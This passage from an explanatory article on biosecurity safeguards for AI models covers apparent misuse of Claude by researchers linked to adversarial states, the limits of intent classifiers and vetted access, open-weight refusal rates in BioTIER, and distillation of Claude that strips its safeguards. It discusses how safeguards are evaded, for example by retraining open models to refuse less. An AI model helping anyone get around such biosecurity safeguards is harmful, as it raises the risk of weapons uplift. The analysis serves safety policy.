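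The cases are weaker evidence of uplift. Safeguards had confined the first scientist to Anthropic's least capable models, and the company judged the models' help to be limited and mostly clerical. Using Claude for the grant application presumably saved time, but nobody measured what the applicant would have written without it. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

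So the concern includes experts as well as novices who lack facts, although these cases don't show that Claude brought any expert closer to a weapon. An expert may gain speed and help with the work, while a novice may gain explanations and corrections. Removing facts is likely to hinder the novice more than the expert.

Anthropic's classifier mostly didn't impede two of the projects, which involved toxins. The company says this was by design, because the classifier targets catastrophic weapons that novices might recreate, and the projects could also have led to medicines. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic runs such programmes, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But any classifier that has only the request to go on has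 this problem, because two people with different aims can ask for the same thing.

Intent is also hard to establish through vetting. A check that only confirmed that someone was a scientist at a real institution might have approved some of these users. Marshall and colleagues list verifying intent among the main obstacles to vetted access, along with shared credentials and uneven oversight between institutions. Anthropic therefore wants to combine checks on people and institutions with records it can search for misuse. By default, it keeps usage data from its Mythos models for 30 days, which is a further drawback for organisations with confidential research.

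### Open weights and copied models

A company's access controls can't stop someone who downloads a comparable model. Even the open-weight model that refused most often in BioTIER refused only 47.1% of the dangerous requests, and users can retrain such a model to refuse fewer. DeepSeek-V3.1, also an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, so users could get some kind of answer to most of them even if other models refused. Many of its answers may have been wrong or of little practical use.

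SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that the most capable closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in general capability. If the same gap held for dangerous skills, restricting access to a new model would give defenders roughly four months to prepare. The gap for a particular skill could be longer or shorter.

Distillation could shorten the gap. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to an unauthorised effort by Alibaba to train its Qwen models. A distilled model can gain some of Claude's reasoning ability without its safeguards. Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not available to the public. This is some evidence that restricting a model also makes it harder to copy, though Anthropic could have missed attempts.

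Some controls work whichever model a person uses. Wintermute and colleagues point to screening by companies that make DNA, biosafety oversight within institutions, and the practical difficulty of building a weapon. An open-weight model can give someone advice, but that person still needs materials and a laboratory. Hacking has fewer physical barriers, so defenders depend more on fixing flaws before attackers find them.

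A developer has to make its main safety choices before it publishes a model's weights. It can filter the training data, remove the parameters that store knowledge of a hazardous subject, or keep the weights private if the model's remaining skills are too dangerous.
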